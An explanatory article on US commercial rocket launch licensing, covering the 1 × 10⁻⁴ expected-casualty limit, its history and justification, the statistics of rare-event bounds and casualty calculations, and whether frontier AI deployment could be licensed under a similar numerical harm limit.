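# Numerical limits on public risk in launch licensing, and whether AI deployment could be licensed the same way

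## Third-party risk limits and the question for AI

US federal rules allow a private company's licensed rocket launch to impose at most 1 × 10⁻⁴ expected casualties on the public, meaning people not involved in the launch. A casualty is a death or serious injury, and "expected" means averaged over all possible outcomes of the flight. If every launch reached this limit, there would be about one public casualty per 10,000 launches. US commercial providers made 154 launches in 2024, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Commercial Space Launch and Reentry Regulations* (2025). At that pace, launches at the limit would cause about one casualty every 65 years.

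The limit appears in eCFR's *Safety Requirements*, the online text of the launch and reentry rules known as Part 450, alongside limits for single individuals, aircraft and nationally important assets. A government could in principle write a similar limit for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, allowing deployment only if the expected harm to outsiders stays below a fixed figure. Whether that would work depends largely on how much of the launch system can be applied to AI.

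### The launch license

A launch license is permission from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to launch a vehicle or bring one back from space. The Commercial Space Launch Act of 1984 gave the Department of Transportation the power to regulate private launches, and the department does so through an office of the FAA. Anyone launching from US territory needs a license, and so does a US citizen or company launching from abroad. The government does not need a license for launches it conducts for itself.

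The applicant calculates the risk, and the FAA checks the calculation as part of its safety review. The Congressional Research Service describes that review as one of five parts of the evaluation (the others cover national policy, the payload, insurance and the environment). Once the FAA accepts an application, it has 180 days to decide, although it can pause that period while it waits for missing information. It can later suspend or revoke the license, and it can fine an operator up to $100,000 per violation, with each day of a continuing violation counting separately.

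The office regulates danger to the public and to property, and leaves the success of the mission to the company. A launch may meet the casualty limit even if the rocket and its expensive satellite are destroyed over empty ocean.

Congress also limited the FAA's authority. According to the FAA's *Changing the Collective Risk Limits for Launches and Reentries* (2016), the statute lets the agency regulate private launches "only to the extent necessary" to protect public health and safety and the safety of property. The full clause, which govinfo publishes, also names the country's international obligations. Under the U.S. Code's *National and Commercial Space Programs*, the Secretary of Transportation must "encourage, facilitate, and promote" private launches. The regulator therefore has a duty to promote the industry it oversees, and it needs a safety reason for each restriction. The FAA relied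 on this mandate in 2016 when it declined to hold private launches to a stricter risk limit than the Air Force and NASA used for their own.

The FAA's stated goal is to keep the public risk from launches to a small fraction of the background risks that people accept in daily life, such as the risk to pedestrians from cars and trucks.

The procedures around the limit are changing faster than the limit itself. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Trump’s Transportation Secretary Sean P. Duffy Announces Five Actions* describes proposed rules from October 2026 that would streamline applications and keep existing safety standards. Jspace News' *FAA proposes three changes to commercial launch safety rules* (2026) covers three proposals that the FAA published on November 9. They would change how operators show that they have guarded against accidents with several casualties, but would leave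 the limit at 1 × 10⁻⁴.

### Who counts as the uninvolved public

eCFR's *Organization and Definitions* defines the public, for any given launch, as the people who are not involved in supporting it. The definition depends on a person's role rather than location. The public therefore includes tourists visiting the launch site, people delivering goods unrelated to the launch, and employees of another rocket company working at the same site.

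Liability law uses a related term, "third party", which excludes the license holder, its contractors and customers, the crew, and space flight participants (people who travel on board without being crew or government astronauts). The term covers a slightly different group from "the public", since federal employees who work on a launch are third parties for insurance purposes under eCFR's *Definitions* but not members of the public for the casualty limit. In debates about risk limits, both terms usually mean people who take no part in an activity and have not agreed to its risk.

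Consent makes a large difference to how much risk the law allows. The casualty limit does not protect the people on board. For them, the FAA's *Human Space Flight Requirements for Crew and Space Flight Participants* relies on informed consent, which means they must know the risks before they fly, while the general public is owed an acceptable level of safety. People living under the flight path cannot weigh the risk and decline it as a passenger can, and they may gain little from the launch or never hear about it. A regulator therefore has to choose for them and has reason to choose cautiously.

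The rules also define an intermediate group, "neighboring operations personnel." These workers have no part in the launch, but they are notified of the operation and must stay at the site for safety, security or other critical tasks. The rules allow each of them to face ten times the individual risk allowed for other members of the public. Working at the site after being notified isn't the same as consenting to the risk, but it is closer to consent than living downrange is.

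### Expected casualties, collective risk and individual risk

Formally, expected casualties (written E_C) are the mean number of casualties per operation that one would predict if the operation were repeated many times. To find the figure, an analyst lists the possible outcomes, multiplies the probability of each by the average number of casualties it would cause, and adds up the products:

E_C = p₁c₁ + p₂c₂ + p₃c₃ + …

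Here is an invented launch with only two harmful outcomes.

| Outcome | Probability per launch | Average casualties if it happens | Contribution to E_C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debris falls on a town of 500 people | 1 in 1,000 | 0.05 | 5 × 10⁻⁵ |
| The vehicle falls on a beach with 200 people | 1 in 100,000 | 3 | 3 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Total | | | 8 × 10⁻⁵ |

The total of 8 × 10⁻⁵ is this launch's collective risk, the expected number of casualties summed over everyone exposed. It is below 1 × 10⁻⁴, so the launch passes. A fairly likely accident that usually hurts nobody and a very unlikely one with three victims contribute similar amounts to the total.

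Individual risk is the probability that one particular person becomes a casualty, and the limit applies to whoever is most exposed. If everyone in the town is equally exposed, each resident's risk is 5 × 10⁻⁵ divided by 500, or one in ten million. For each person on the beach, it is 3 × 10⁻⁵ divided by 200, or 1.5 in ten million. Both are well under the individual limit of one in a million (1 × 10⁻⁶) per launch.

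Each limit catches cases that the other misses. Adding a farmer who lives alone near the launch pad and faces a risk of 5 × 10⁻⁶ raises the collective risk only to 8.5 × 10⁻⁵, which still passes, but the farmer's own risk is five times the individual limit. In a city of one million people, each at half the individual limit, nobody's personal risk is too high, but the expected casualties come to 0.5, which is 5,000 times the collective limit. The range-safety text *Risk Concepts, Metrics and Definitions* explains that an individual risk is a probability and can never exceed one, while a collective risk is the average number of casualties expected in a group. That number can be any size if enough people are exposed.

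"Serious injury" also needs a definition. The FAA's *High Fidelity Flight Safety Analysis* (2024) uses level 3 or higher on the Abbreviated Injury Scale, where level 3 means an injury that requires a hospital stay. Proposals for AI limits usually count only deaths, so an AI limit set at the same number as the launch limit would permit more total harm.

### Chance variation and epistemic uncertainty

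A figure such as 8 × 10⁻⁵ is less precise than it looks, because nobody knows its inputs exactly. Even if analysts knew that a rocket fails on exactly 2% of its flights, they could not predict whether the next flight would fail. Risk analysts call this chance variation aleatory uncertainty, and E_C already averages over it. Epistemic uncertainty comes from lack of knowledge, such as not knowing whether the true failure rate is 2% or 4%. More flights or better models can reduce it.

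Epistemic uncertainty can be large even for a rocket with a long flight record. The Delta II had failed 9 times in 227 launches when analysts assessed its flight for GRAIL, a NASA mission to the Moon. The FAA reports that valid methods gave failure probabilities from under 2% to over 4%, depending on whether and how the analyst accounted for the rocket becoming more reliable over time. Expected casualties rise in proportion to the probability of failure, so a launch with 8 × 10⁻⁵ expected casualties on the lower estimate would have about 1.6 × 10⁻⁴ on the higher one. The choice between valid methods can therefore determine whether a flight meets the risk limit.

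Larson and Wilde (2021), in *Treatment of Uncertainty in Flight Safety Analysis*, which the FAA later issued as guidance, distinguish values that stay unknown from values that vary until launch day. Months ahead, an operator doesn't know the wind, the exact position of a ship that serves as a launch platform or the number of people on a nearby beach, but it can learn these, or narrow them down a great deal, shortly before ignition. Larson and Wilde argue that the final decision should use the best information obtainable at that moment, and so an operator cannot cite uncertainty about something it could have checked.

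### The rule of three

Often the only direct evidence about a rare accident is that it has not happened yet. Statisticians use the rule of three to turn that record into a bound on the accident's probability. If an event has not occurred in n independent trials, the 95% upper bound on its probability per trial is about 3/n.

The derivation is short. Let p be the probability of the event in each trial. The chance that one trial passes without the event is 1 − p, and the chance that n independent trials all do is (1 − p)ⁿ. The bound is the value of p at which a clean run this long would have only a 5% chance of occurring:

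(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p. So np ≈ 3, and p ≈ 3/n.

After 100 clean trials, the rule gives an upper bound of 3%, close to the exact value of 2.95%. The 95% confidence level means that, over repeated use, the method gives a bound below the true probability at most one time in twenty. It does not mean the true probability has a 95% chance of being below 3/n. That conclusion would also require assumptions about which values were plausible before the trials began.

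The approximation is inaccurate for very few trials, so one has to solve the equation itself. Two successful flights give an upper bound of 78% on the probability of failure, so they show very little. One FAA formula assigns a new rocket with two successes a failure probability of 0.28, and the agency estimates a chance of about 20% that the true value is at least twice as high. That estimate seems to come from the same arithmetic, since a rocket that fails 56% of the time has a 0.44², or 19%, chance of succeeding on both flights.

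The rule assumes that the trials are independent and that p stays the same. Range analysts make this assumption for rockets too. The FAA concedes that it is not exactly true, because engineers modify vehicles between flights, especially after a failure, and because manufacturing and weather vary.

Now apply the rule to the launch limit. To show from the record alone that fewer than one launch in 10,000 harms a member of the public, one would need about 30,000 launches without a casualty. At the 2024 pace that takes around 195 years. The US Air Force had conducted over 5,000 launches under an earlier limit by 2010, and even a perfect record over 5,000 launches gives a bound of only 6 × 10⁻⁴, six times too high. (Bounding E_C itself is harder still, since a single rare accident could have many victims.)

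A safe record therefore cannot establish that a launch meets the limit, so operators calculate the risk. They split the accident into steps, such as the rocket failing, debris reaching a populated place and a fragment injuring someone, and estimate each step separately. Rockets fail often enough for operators to estimate the first step by counting failures, and physics and census data provide much of the evidence for the others.

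### The question for AI

No jurisdiction appears to use a numerical probability of harm to decide whether a frontier AI system may be deployed. The European Union's AI Act, the broadest AI law so far, defines risk as a combination of the probability and severity of harm, but it sets no maximum probability. It sorts AI systems mainly by their use and general-purpose models by their capabilities. A narrower national rule might set a numerical limit.

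A government that wanted such a limit would face two problems. The first is specifying what the limit covers. The launch rule has a natural unit, one flight, which for an orbital launch runs from liftoff to orbital insertion. It limits the total risk from debris, toxic release and distant blast effects. A deployed AI model may run for months in many copies, and people other than its developer may use it to do harm. The government would have to decide what corresponds to one launch, which deaths to attribute to the model, and whether a user who accepted the terms of service still counts as a member of the uninvolved public.

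The second is whether anyone can verify that a given system meets the limit. Part 450 requires a statistically valid analysis whose results are consistent with, or more conservative than, past mishaps, tests and other benchmarks. Rocket operators can attempt this because they have failures to count and can trace the physical steps from a failure to an injury. If AI developers cannot trace comparable steps, they have only the clean record and the rule of three, and no developer may be able to show that it meets even a well-drafted limit. A regulator would then have to refuse every application, accept numbers that it cannot check, or license on conditions that do not depend on a probability.

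## Choosing the numerical limit for rocket launches

The FAA has set a collective limit for commercial launches three times, in 1999, 2006 and 2016, and each time it took the number from the US Air Force. Most of the published reasoning for the current figure of 1 × 10⁻⁴ comes from the military test ranges, which compared launches with aircraft flying overhead.

### The limits in Part 450

eCFR's *Safety criteria* sets these limits for people and property, apart from aircraft, which have a limit of their own.

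| Who or what the limit protects | Measure | Limit per launch |
|---|---|---|
| The public as a whole | Expected casualties | 1 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Neighboring operations personnel as a whole | Expected casualties | 2 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Any one member of the public | Probability of becoming a casualty | 1 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Any one of the neighboring personnel | Probability of becoming a casualty | 1 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Each critical asset | Probability that it stops functioning | 1 × 10⁻³ |
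| Each critical payload | Probability that it stops functioning | 1 × 10⁻⁴ |

A reentry must meet the same limits separately. The FAA decides case by case about any hazard to people other than debris, toxic release and distant blast effects. Federal agencies identify the critical assets they own or depend on, and the FAA can set a lower probability limit for any of them if the national interest requires it.

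Launch ranges have long set the individual risk limit for neighboring workers ten times higher than the limit for outsiders. The Range Commanders Council's *Common Risk Criteria Standards for National Test Ranges* (2020), a supplement in which the military ranges explain their common limits, traces the idea to Chauncey Starr's work on voluntary risk. Starr concluded that people accept about 1,000 times more risk, for the same benefit, when they choose it themselves. Later researchers found that this factor was too high and varied widely, and the council settled on ten, in line with NASA and the British safety regulator.

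The council bases its limit for range equipment on how often a range can tolerate losing it. Suppose equipment must be available 89.29% of the time and takes two years to restore after a hit. The range can then tolerate about one loss every 17 years, or 0.06 a year. Spread over 33 launches a year, that is 0.0018 per launch, which the council tightens to 1 × 10⁻³, the same as the FAA's limit for critical assets. A limit for people can't be calculated this way, because there is no agreed number of injured bystanders that is tolerable.

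### From 30 × 10⁻⁶ to 1 × 10⁻⁴

Congress authorized the missile range at Cape Canaveral in 1949. A report to the House of Representatives defended the site by saying that missiles would be "no more dangerous than conventional airplanes flying overhead." The council concedes that this language was meant to calm public fears and is not binding today, but the Air Force later wrote the same comparison into its range requirements.

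By the late 1990s the Air Force was using a figure of 30 × 10⁻⁶ expected casualties per launch. Under its 1997 requirements, a launch at or below this level could go ahead without review by senior management. So the number began, at least in part, as a rule about who had to approve a launch. The council also adopted 30 × 10⁻⁶ in 1997, but as a figure for expected deaths from inert debris.

The FAA turned the Air Force figure into a legal limit in 1999. It applied the limit only to debris, because the ranges already delayed launches when toxic gas or blast waves might reach the public. In 2000 it proposed a combined limit of 30 × 10⁻⁶ for all three hazards, and companies objected that this was too strict. According to the FAA's later proposal in the Federal Register (2014), the agency considered a higher combined limit but thought it "would have been difficult to justify in the absence of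 historical data." In 2006 it instead gave each hazard its own limit of 30 × 10⁻⁶.

That meant a launch with 30 × 10⁻⁶ from each of the three hazards, 90 × 10⁻⁶ in all, could fly, but a launch with 31 × 10⁻⁶ from debris and nothing from the other two could not, even though it would hurt about a third as many people on average.

In 2010, after more than 5,000 launches, the Air Force replaced its separate limits with a combined limit of 100 × 10⁻⁶. NASA did the same that year, after about 129 launches under the old standard. Meanwhile, the FAA had to waive its own limit for every commercial flight to the International Space Station, and in 2016 it adopted the same combined limit, written as 1 × 10⁻⁴.

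The total allowed risk rose only from 90 to 100 × 10⁻⁶, but the limit rose much more for most launches because one hazard usually accounts for most of the risk. Conditions that raise the risk from one hazard tend to lower the risk from another. For a SpaceX launch in 2012, the estimates were 98 to 121 × 10⁻⁶ for debris, under 10 × 10⁻⁶ for toxic release and essentially zero for blast. The limit for a launch like that more than tripled, from 30 to 100 × 10⁻⁶. The FAA also rounds results to one significant digit, so even 149 × 10⁻⁶ passes. Under the rule, a launch and the reentry that follows it also no longer count against a single debris limit of 30 × 10⁻⁶.

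The council argues that 100 × 10⁻⁶ casualties is no weaker than its 1997 limit. In a typical mix of inert and explosive debris, about a quarter of casualties are deaths, so 100 × 10⁻⁶ casualties corresponds to about 25 × 10⁻⁶ deaths, below the old limit of 30 × 10⁻⁶ deaths. This argument holds for the council's limit but not for the FAA's, which had counted serious injuries from the start.

### The comparison with aircraft

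The council's policy is that a launch should expose the public to no more risk than "comparable involuntary activities". These are man-made, regulated, of vital national interest, and dangerous to people who did not choose them. Civil aviation meets all the conditions, and there are decades of data on people whom crashing aircraft have killed or hurt on the ground. The council gets from those data to the launch limit in five steps:

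1. Someone living within five miles of one of the 100 busiest US airports had, in 2000, an average risk of about 3 × 10⁻⁸ per year of being killed by a crashing aircraft.
2. Such crashes cause two to three casualties for every death, so the risk of becoming a casualty is about 1 × 10⁻⁷ per year.
3. A large rocket typically puts about 300,000 people near the launch site at risk. If each of them faced the airport risk, the total would be 0.03 casualties per year.
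4. Launch risks come from models, which may be wrong by a factor of ten or more, so the council divides by ten. This gives 0.003 casualties per year.
5. At 30 missions a year, each mission may contribute 0.003 ÷ 30, or 1 × 10⁻⁴.

The strength of this argument is that someone who disagrees can point to the step they dispute. But several steps are not firmly grounded. In the last step, the council assumed 30 launches a year to be cautious. The two main US ranges were seeing about 15, and using that number would double the limit to 2 × 10⁻⁴. A range that launched 90 times a year, each time at the council's limit, would reach three times the annual target. *Unnecessary risks created by uncontrolled rocket reentries* (2022) raises a similar objection to the 1-in-10,000 casualty threshold that the United States, France and the European Space Agency apply to falling space hardware, arguing that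 it ignores the cumulative effect of a fast-growing number of launches.

The tenfold margin in the fourth step is also a judgment. Paul Wilde, an FAA engineer who has written much of the published rationale, uses a smaller one. His 2014 slides for a United Nations committee, *Public Risk Criteria and Rationale for Commercial Launch and Reentry*, recommend an annual risk about three times lower than aviation's, mainly because of how people and the industry would react to an accident. Launches are unfamiliar, their benefits seem to go to a few, and the people underneath have no control over them. Rockets also stay grounded for much longer than aircraft after an accident. The two accounts support the same limit with different margins and for different reasons, which suggests that the limit was more settled than the argument for it. The dates also suggest this, because the airport study behind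 the first step appeared in 2001, four years after the council had adopted 30 × 10⁻⁶ deaths per mission, the figure that the same calculation gives for deaths.

The comparison with aviation also depends on whether risk is counted per flight or over a period of time. Wilde reports that an average airliner flight causes about 1 × 10⁻⁶ casualties on the ground, so a launch at the limit is as dangerous to people below as 100 airliner flights. Launches come out safer only when the risks are added up over a year, because a busy airport handles hundreds of flights a day. The council estimates the risk to people around Los Angeles airport at about 5 × 10⁻⁴ deaths per day, and around the small airport at Melbourne, Florida, at about 9 × 10⁻⁵, compared with its supplementary limit of 3 × 10⁻⁵ deaths for a launch.

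A regulator could compare launches with everyday risks, but the resulting limit depends heavily on which risks it chooses. In 1999 the FAA defined background risk as the risks people accept voluntarily in daily life, while the council uses involuntary risks, for which people demand much more safety. The statistics can also be unreliable. The council cites an annual risk of 2 × 10⁻⁵ of dying in a car accident in the United States, while Wilde cites 1.5 × 10⁻⁴, more than seven times as high. Wilde's figure is the plausible one, because the country had over 40,000 road deaths a year in a population of about 300 million.

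### The dispute over the level

Nine companies and individuals commented on the FAA's proposal, and most supported it. The serious disagreement was over whether 1 × 10⁻⁴ was too low and what could justify raising the limit at all.

Blue Origin asked for a limit of 1 × 10⁻³. It pointed out that federal ranges had sometimes accepted that much risk for the government's own reentries, and argued that private companies should face the standard the government met in practice. If the FAA published one number and regularly allowed another, companies could not know the real limit. At the 2024 pace, flights that each carried that much risk would cause about one casualty every six or seven years. Orbital Sciences, which flew cargo to the space station, supported the proposal but wanted the FAA to go further, by finding the highest collective risk in the history of US launches and basing the limit on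 that "successful precedent".

The FAA rejected both. It said too few launches had flown above 1 × 10⁻⁴ without casualties to justify departing from the Air Force and NASA standard. It also held that a routine limit should be stricter than what a regulator tolerates in unusual cases or for a short time. For example, its own aviation rules allow short-term risks orders of magnitude above the long-term ones. This second reason is the better answer to Orbital Sciences, because if the highest risk ever accepted became the normal limit, each exception would loosen the rule for everyone and later exceptions would loosen it further.

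It is a weaker answer to Blue Origin's point about predictability, because an operator planning a flight at 3 × 10⁻⁴ still had to guess whether the FAA would make an exception.

ACTA, a consultancy that calculates launch risks, accepted a limit of around 100 × 10⁻⁶ as reasonable but opposed the rounding, which in its view raised the limit to 50% above Air Force and NASA practice. It also disputed the FAA's reasons, arguing that the success of a small number of missions flown under waivers was statistically irrelevant and that a developing industry could reasonably keep asking for waivers. An individual commenter said the FAA should raise the limit only after determining that the higher number still protected the public adequately.

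The FAA replied that it was not relying on the success of past launches. It cited its limited mandate and two expert agencies' conclusion that the data did not justify a limit below 100 × 10⁻⁶. But the agency's 2014 proposal had relied heavily on past launches. The FAA wrote in the Federal Register that it "now has the requisite historical data" and listed over 100 US launches and reentries with predicted risks well above 100 × 10⁻⁶ and no casualties. These included 20 Space Shuttle reentries at three or more times that level. The final rule's economic analysis also cites 238 commercial launches since 1989, at least four of which had exceeded the old limits without hurting anyone.

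ACTA was right about the statistics. A hundred flights at 3 × 10⁻⁴ would produce 0.03 casualties on average, so a record with no casualties would be likely at that level and even at one ten times higher. The Air Force's 5,000 launches are too few to show that either limit was met or to distinguish between the two. If every launch had carried an expected 30 × 10⁻⁶ casualties, the chance of no casualties at all would be at least 86%, and at 100 × 10⁻⁶ it would still be at least 61%. Past launches can still be used, for example, to correct the failure rates and debris models used in the calculation, and a series of casualties would have shown that something was badly wrong.

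Without the record, the FAA's case rests on precedent. There are good reasons to follow it. Government and private rockets fly from the same pads over the same towns, and it would be odd to protect residents differently depending on who owns the rocket. A shared number is also easier to defend in court, where an agency has to show a rational connection between the facts and its choice. But the precedents are not independent. The FAA justified 1 × 10⁻⁴ in 2016 by citing the Air Force, NASA and the council's standard, and the council's 2020 supplement supports its own limit by citing those of NASA and the FAA. Australia's limit of 100 × 10⁻⁶ adds somewhat more support, because the government there first commissioned its own study, which also settled on aviation as the benchmark. The first regulator in a field has no precedent to follow.

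### Costs and benefits

Federal agencies have to show that the benefits of a rule justify its costs. For the 2016 rule, the FAA counted the savings from less waiver paperwork as the benefit. It expected the higher limit to make 38 waivers unnecessary between 2016 and 2025. Each would have cost the company $137,000 to $195,000 and the FAA $81,000 to $244,000, so the total saving came to between $8.3 million and $16.7 million. Two years earlier, the estimate had been $0.3 million to $1 million. The FAA expected "no or minimal societal costs", reasoning that it would have approved most of these flights anyway.

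If the risk of all 38 flights had risen from 90 × 10⁻⁶ to 149 × 10⁻⁶ expected casualties per flight, the total would have risen by about 0.0022 expected casualties over ten years. At $10 million per casualty, roughly the value that US agencies place on preventing a death, the added harm is worth about $22,000, far less than the savings.

The same arithmetic would justify a much looser limit. Avoiding a single waiver saves at least $218,000, which at $10 million per casualty is equivalent to 0.02 expected casualties, some 200 times the limit. Nobody in the rulemaking proposed a limit close to that. A cost-benefit test makes the trade explicit and can show when a restriction costs far more than the harm it prevents. But a calculation like this one treats a bystander's death as an ordinary expense. It also leaves out the public reaction and the chance that one accident would ground the industry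 for years, which Wilde considers decisive. Estimates of those effects would be at least as uncertain as the casualty figures.

### Limits in nuclear power, aviation and British safety regulation

Other industries have well-known numbers too, but they measure different things.

| Field | Figure | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| US commercial launch | 1 × 10⁻⁴ | Expected casualties per launch |
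| US nuclear power | 1 × 10⁻⁶ | Large radioactive releases per year of reactor operation |
| Airliner design | 1 × 10⁻⁹ | Probability per flight hour of each catastrophic failure condition |
| British safety regulation | 1 × 10⁻⁴ and 1 × 10⁻⁶ | Probability of death per year for one member of the public |

The aviation and rocket figures in the middle column measure different things, so they do not show that aviation is 100,000 times stricter than rocketry. The aviation figure applies to one type of failure at a time, such as the loss of all flight controls, and an airliner has many of them. It is mainly meant to protect the people on board, and it does not measure how many people would die. Converting it into expected casualties on the ground would require assumptions about the number of failure types, the length of flights and the population underneath.

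The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission first stated its safety goals in words. People living near a plant should bear "no significant additional risk to life and health", and the risk to society should be no greater than that of generating electricity in other ways. The commission then quantified the first goal by specifying that a nearby resident's risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should not exceed 0.1% of the risk from all other accidents. Wilde attributes the strictness of nuclear limits to public fear of an unfamiliar technology that could cause prolonged suffering, and concludes that one limit would not suit every industry.

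British regulators use two numbers. They consider a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per year intolerable for a member of the public, whatever the benefits, and a risk below about 1 in a million per year broadly acceptable. Between the two, the operator must reduce the risk until any further reduction would cost grossly more than it is worth. The council uses these figures to defend the limit on individual risk of 1 × 10⁻⁶ per mission, arguing that a person would have to be at the most exposed spot for more than a hundred missions in a year to exceed the upper British figure.

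US military ranges follow part of this approach. The Range Commanders Council's *Common Risk Criteria Standards for National Test Ranges* (2023) requires risk reduction as far as is practical for the mission, and says that "acceptable" risks are properly understood as tolerable ones, which a commander puts up with to gain some benefit. In 2014, ACTA suggested that the FAA adopt a similar approach, requiring more analysis and precautions above 30 × 10⁻⁶ and still more above 100 × 10⁻⁶. The FAA saw possible value in the idea but kept a single limit because it considered the change too large for that rulemaking.

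## Calculating the expected casualties of a launch

An operator calculates a launch's expected casualties by tracing each possible accident from the first malfunction to an injury on the ground. The probability of failure is often very uncertain, especially for a new rocket. The expected casualties can still be low, because few people live or travel under most launch paths.

### The steps of the analysis

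The operator starts by dividing the flight into phases and listing what could go wrong in each. The FAA's *Probability of Failure Analysis*, draft guidance from August 2025, treats brief events such as stage separation separately, because a failure is more likely then than just before or after. It describes a failure mode by the system where it starts, its effect on the rocket and the point in the flight when it happens. For example, a pump may fail in a second stage's only engine during its burn, leaving the stage without thrust. On a stage with several engines, the same failure would only reduce thrust, and the rocket would follow a different path.

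In this calculation, a flight that drops debris outside the planned area counts as a failure even if it delivers its satellite. A satellite that never works doesn't count as a failure if every piece of the rocket followed its planned path.

The operator then divides the total failure probability among the phases and failure modes. A later phase can fail only if the earlier ones succeed. If the first stage fails on 30% of launches and the second stage fails on 20% of the flights that reach it, the second stage fails on 14% of all launches. An unreliable first stage lowers the calculated risk to people far downrange, because fewer flights get that far.

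Under the rules in the eCFR, the operator must next simulate how the rocket would deviate from its planned path after each kind of malfunction, until it breaks up, hits the ground or reaches orbit. The simulation must include the chance that the flight safety system, which can end a straying flight, also fails. Its main output is the rocket's likely position and velocity at the end of each simulated flight, because these largely determine where the debris goes.

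For each break-up, the operator estimates the number and type of fragments from the rocket's structure, its materials and the force of any explosion. Wind, drag and the push from the explosion scatter the fragments, so the operator then calculates the probability of each type landing at each location.

The operator also needs a map showing where people will be at the time of the launch and how many will be in buildings, vehicles or ships. A beach may be crowded at noon and empty at midnight. A roof can stop a light fragment, but a heavy one may bring the roof down on several people.

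The last input is the casualty area. Lexaris' *14 CFR Part 420*, a copy of the FAA's launch-site rules, defines it as the area in which every unprotected person is assumed to become a casualty. It is larger than the fragment because the fragment also hits a person standing just beside the point of impact. If one allows 30 centimeters for a person's body, a round piece about two meters across, falling straight down, has a casualty area of roughly 5 square meters.

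### The formula and an invented example

For debris, the calculation comes down to one sum:

E_C = Σ P_i × N_ij × q_ijk × A_jk × D_k

The sum runs over every failure scenario i, fragment type j and populated area k.

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| P_i | Probability that failure scenario i happens during the launch |
| N_ij | Number of fragments of type j that the scenario produces |
| q_ijk | Probability that one of those fragments lands in area k |
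| A_jk | Casualty area of a type j fragment, given how people in area k are sheltered |
| D_k | People per unit of area in area k |

The operator models toxic release and distant blast separately and adds their expected casualties to the total.

The FAA's launch-site rules use a simpler version of this calculation. In the Code of Federal Regulations (2010), the applicant adds up the expected casualties in the populated areas under a flight corridor. One method in the current rules, which CustomsMobile reprints, sets the failure probability at 0.10 for any guided expendable rocket, so the applicant does not have to estimate it.

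In a hypothetical launch, the rocket has a 0.02 probability of failing at a point where its debris would fall on an inhabited region. If it does, it breaks into 40 fragments, each with a casualty area of 5 square meters. All of them land in the region, where 10 people per square kilometer are outdoors. The rest of the flight endangers nobody.

1. The fragments have a total casualty area of 40 × 5 = 200 square meters, or 0.0002 square kilometers.
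2. At 10 people per square kilometer, a failure causes 0.0002 × 10 = 0.002 expected casualties. (This is the conditional expected casualties, which Part 450 also tests separately.)
3. The failure has a probability of 0.02, so E_C = 0.02 × 0.002 = 4 × 10⁻⁵.

The launch passes because its expected casualties are less than half of the 1 × 10⁻⁴ that the rule allows. The size of the region doesn't affect this total, because a larger region spreads the fragments more thinly but contains proportionally more people. It does affect the risk to each person. In a region of 1,000 square kilometers, 10,000 people would share the risk, and each would face a 4 × 10⁻⁹ chance of becoming a casualty.

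The table shows what happens when the inputs change.

| Case | Failure probability | People per km² | Expected casualties per failure | E_C | Meets the limit? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original launch | 0.02 | 10 | 0.002 | 4 × 10⁻⁵ | Yes |
| Failure twice as likely | 0.04 | 10 | 0.002 | 8 × 10⁻⁵ | Yes |
| Ten times as many people | 0.02 | 100 | 0.02 | 4 × 10⁻⁴ | No |
| Both changes | 0.04 | 100 | 0.02 | 8 × 10⁻⁴ | No |
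| Certain failure, almost nobody there | 1 | 0.1 | 0.00002 | 2 × 10⁻⁵ | Yes |

A failure probability of 0.02 over a single region is high. Suppose instead that the rocket has a 2% chance of failing during the whole flight, spread evenly over 500 seconds, and that its debris could reach the region during only 25 of them. The probability of a failure in those 25 seconds is 0.001, and E_C falls to 2 × 10⁻⁶. Downrange, rockets cross whole countries quickly, which is one reason operators can fly over inhabited land.

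### Why an unreliable rocket can pass

In the last row of the table, the rocket fails every time, but the expected casualties are still well below the collective limit. Similarly, many real rockets drop a used stage into the ocean on every launch, and the hazard analysis must assign this planned impact a probability of one. These flights are acceptable because the stage lands where there are hardly any people.

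Launches keep E_C small mainly by exposing few people. E_C is proportional to both failure probability and population density, but density varies far more. All else equal, a rocket that always fails has only 50 times the E_C of one that fails 2% of the time. Density ranges from almost zero at sea to more than 10,000 people per square kilometer in a large city.

New companies depend on this. The FAA's *Guide to Probability of Failure Analysis for New Expendable Launch Vehicles* (2005) counted launches worldwide from 1980 to 2002 and found that developers with no earlier success failed on 8 of 11 attempts. A rocket that fails that often can still meet the limit if its average failure causes no more than 1.4 × 10⁻⁴ casualties. With the debris from the invented example, this requires a population density below 0.7 people per square kilometer.

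Operators keep exposure low by launching from coasts, choosing paths over water and ending flights that stray, and they can also move people out of the way. Under Part 450, they must identify any land, sea or airspace that must be monitored, publicized, controlled or evacuated, including places where the launch can meet the collective limit only if fewer people are present. They must also list the ten population centers that contribute most to the risk, and any other that accounts for more than 1% of the limit. If one town accounts for much of the risk, the operator can look for a path that avoids it.

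E_C is therefore a poor measure of how reliable a rocket is, since the same vehicle may meet the limit from one launch site and exceed it from another. Anyone applying such a limit to a different technology has to find out whether its operators can also keep people out of harm's way. If they can't, the failure probability would have to be very small to meet the limit.

### Failure probability for new rockets

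A new rocket has almost no record from which to estimate P. Part 450 sets only general requirements for the estimate. For a vehicle or stage with fewer than two flights, it must account for earlier flights of vehicles built and launched in similar circumstances, whether by the same developer or others. Once the vehicle or stage has flown twice, the estimate must account for its own record "in a statistically valid manner".

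The older rules, Part 417, included a specific method for estimating a rocket's probability of failure. The FAA (2026) moved all licensing to Part 450 in March 2026, so the method is now mainly of historical interest, but it shows how much judgment can go into a single probability. In 2000 the agency had proposed a cruder method, with a fixed failure probability of 0.31 for a rocket's first 15 flights and 0.10 for the next 15.

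The 2005 guide replaced those fixed values with confidence limits, which give a range of failure probabilities that fit the record. For the first two flights, the analyst used the upper end of a 60% confidence range based on the record of similar rockets. New developers had failed on 8 of 11 attempts, which gives a failure probability of about 0.86, and experienced developers had failed on 5 of 18, which gives about 0.40. The FAA could adjust these values if a company's circumstances justified it.

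After two flights, the analyst switched to the rocket's own record. Two flights without a failure gave an estimate of 0.28, in two steps:

1. Find the failure probability p at which two successes in a row would have only a 20% chance. This is the 80% upper confidence limit. Solving (1 − p)² = 0.20 gives 1 − p = 0.447, so p = 0.553.
2. Take the midpoint between zero and that limit. This is 0.553 ÷ 2 = 0.276, which rounds to 0.28.

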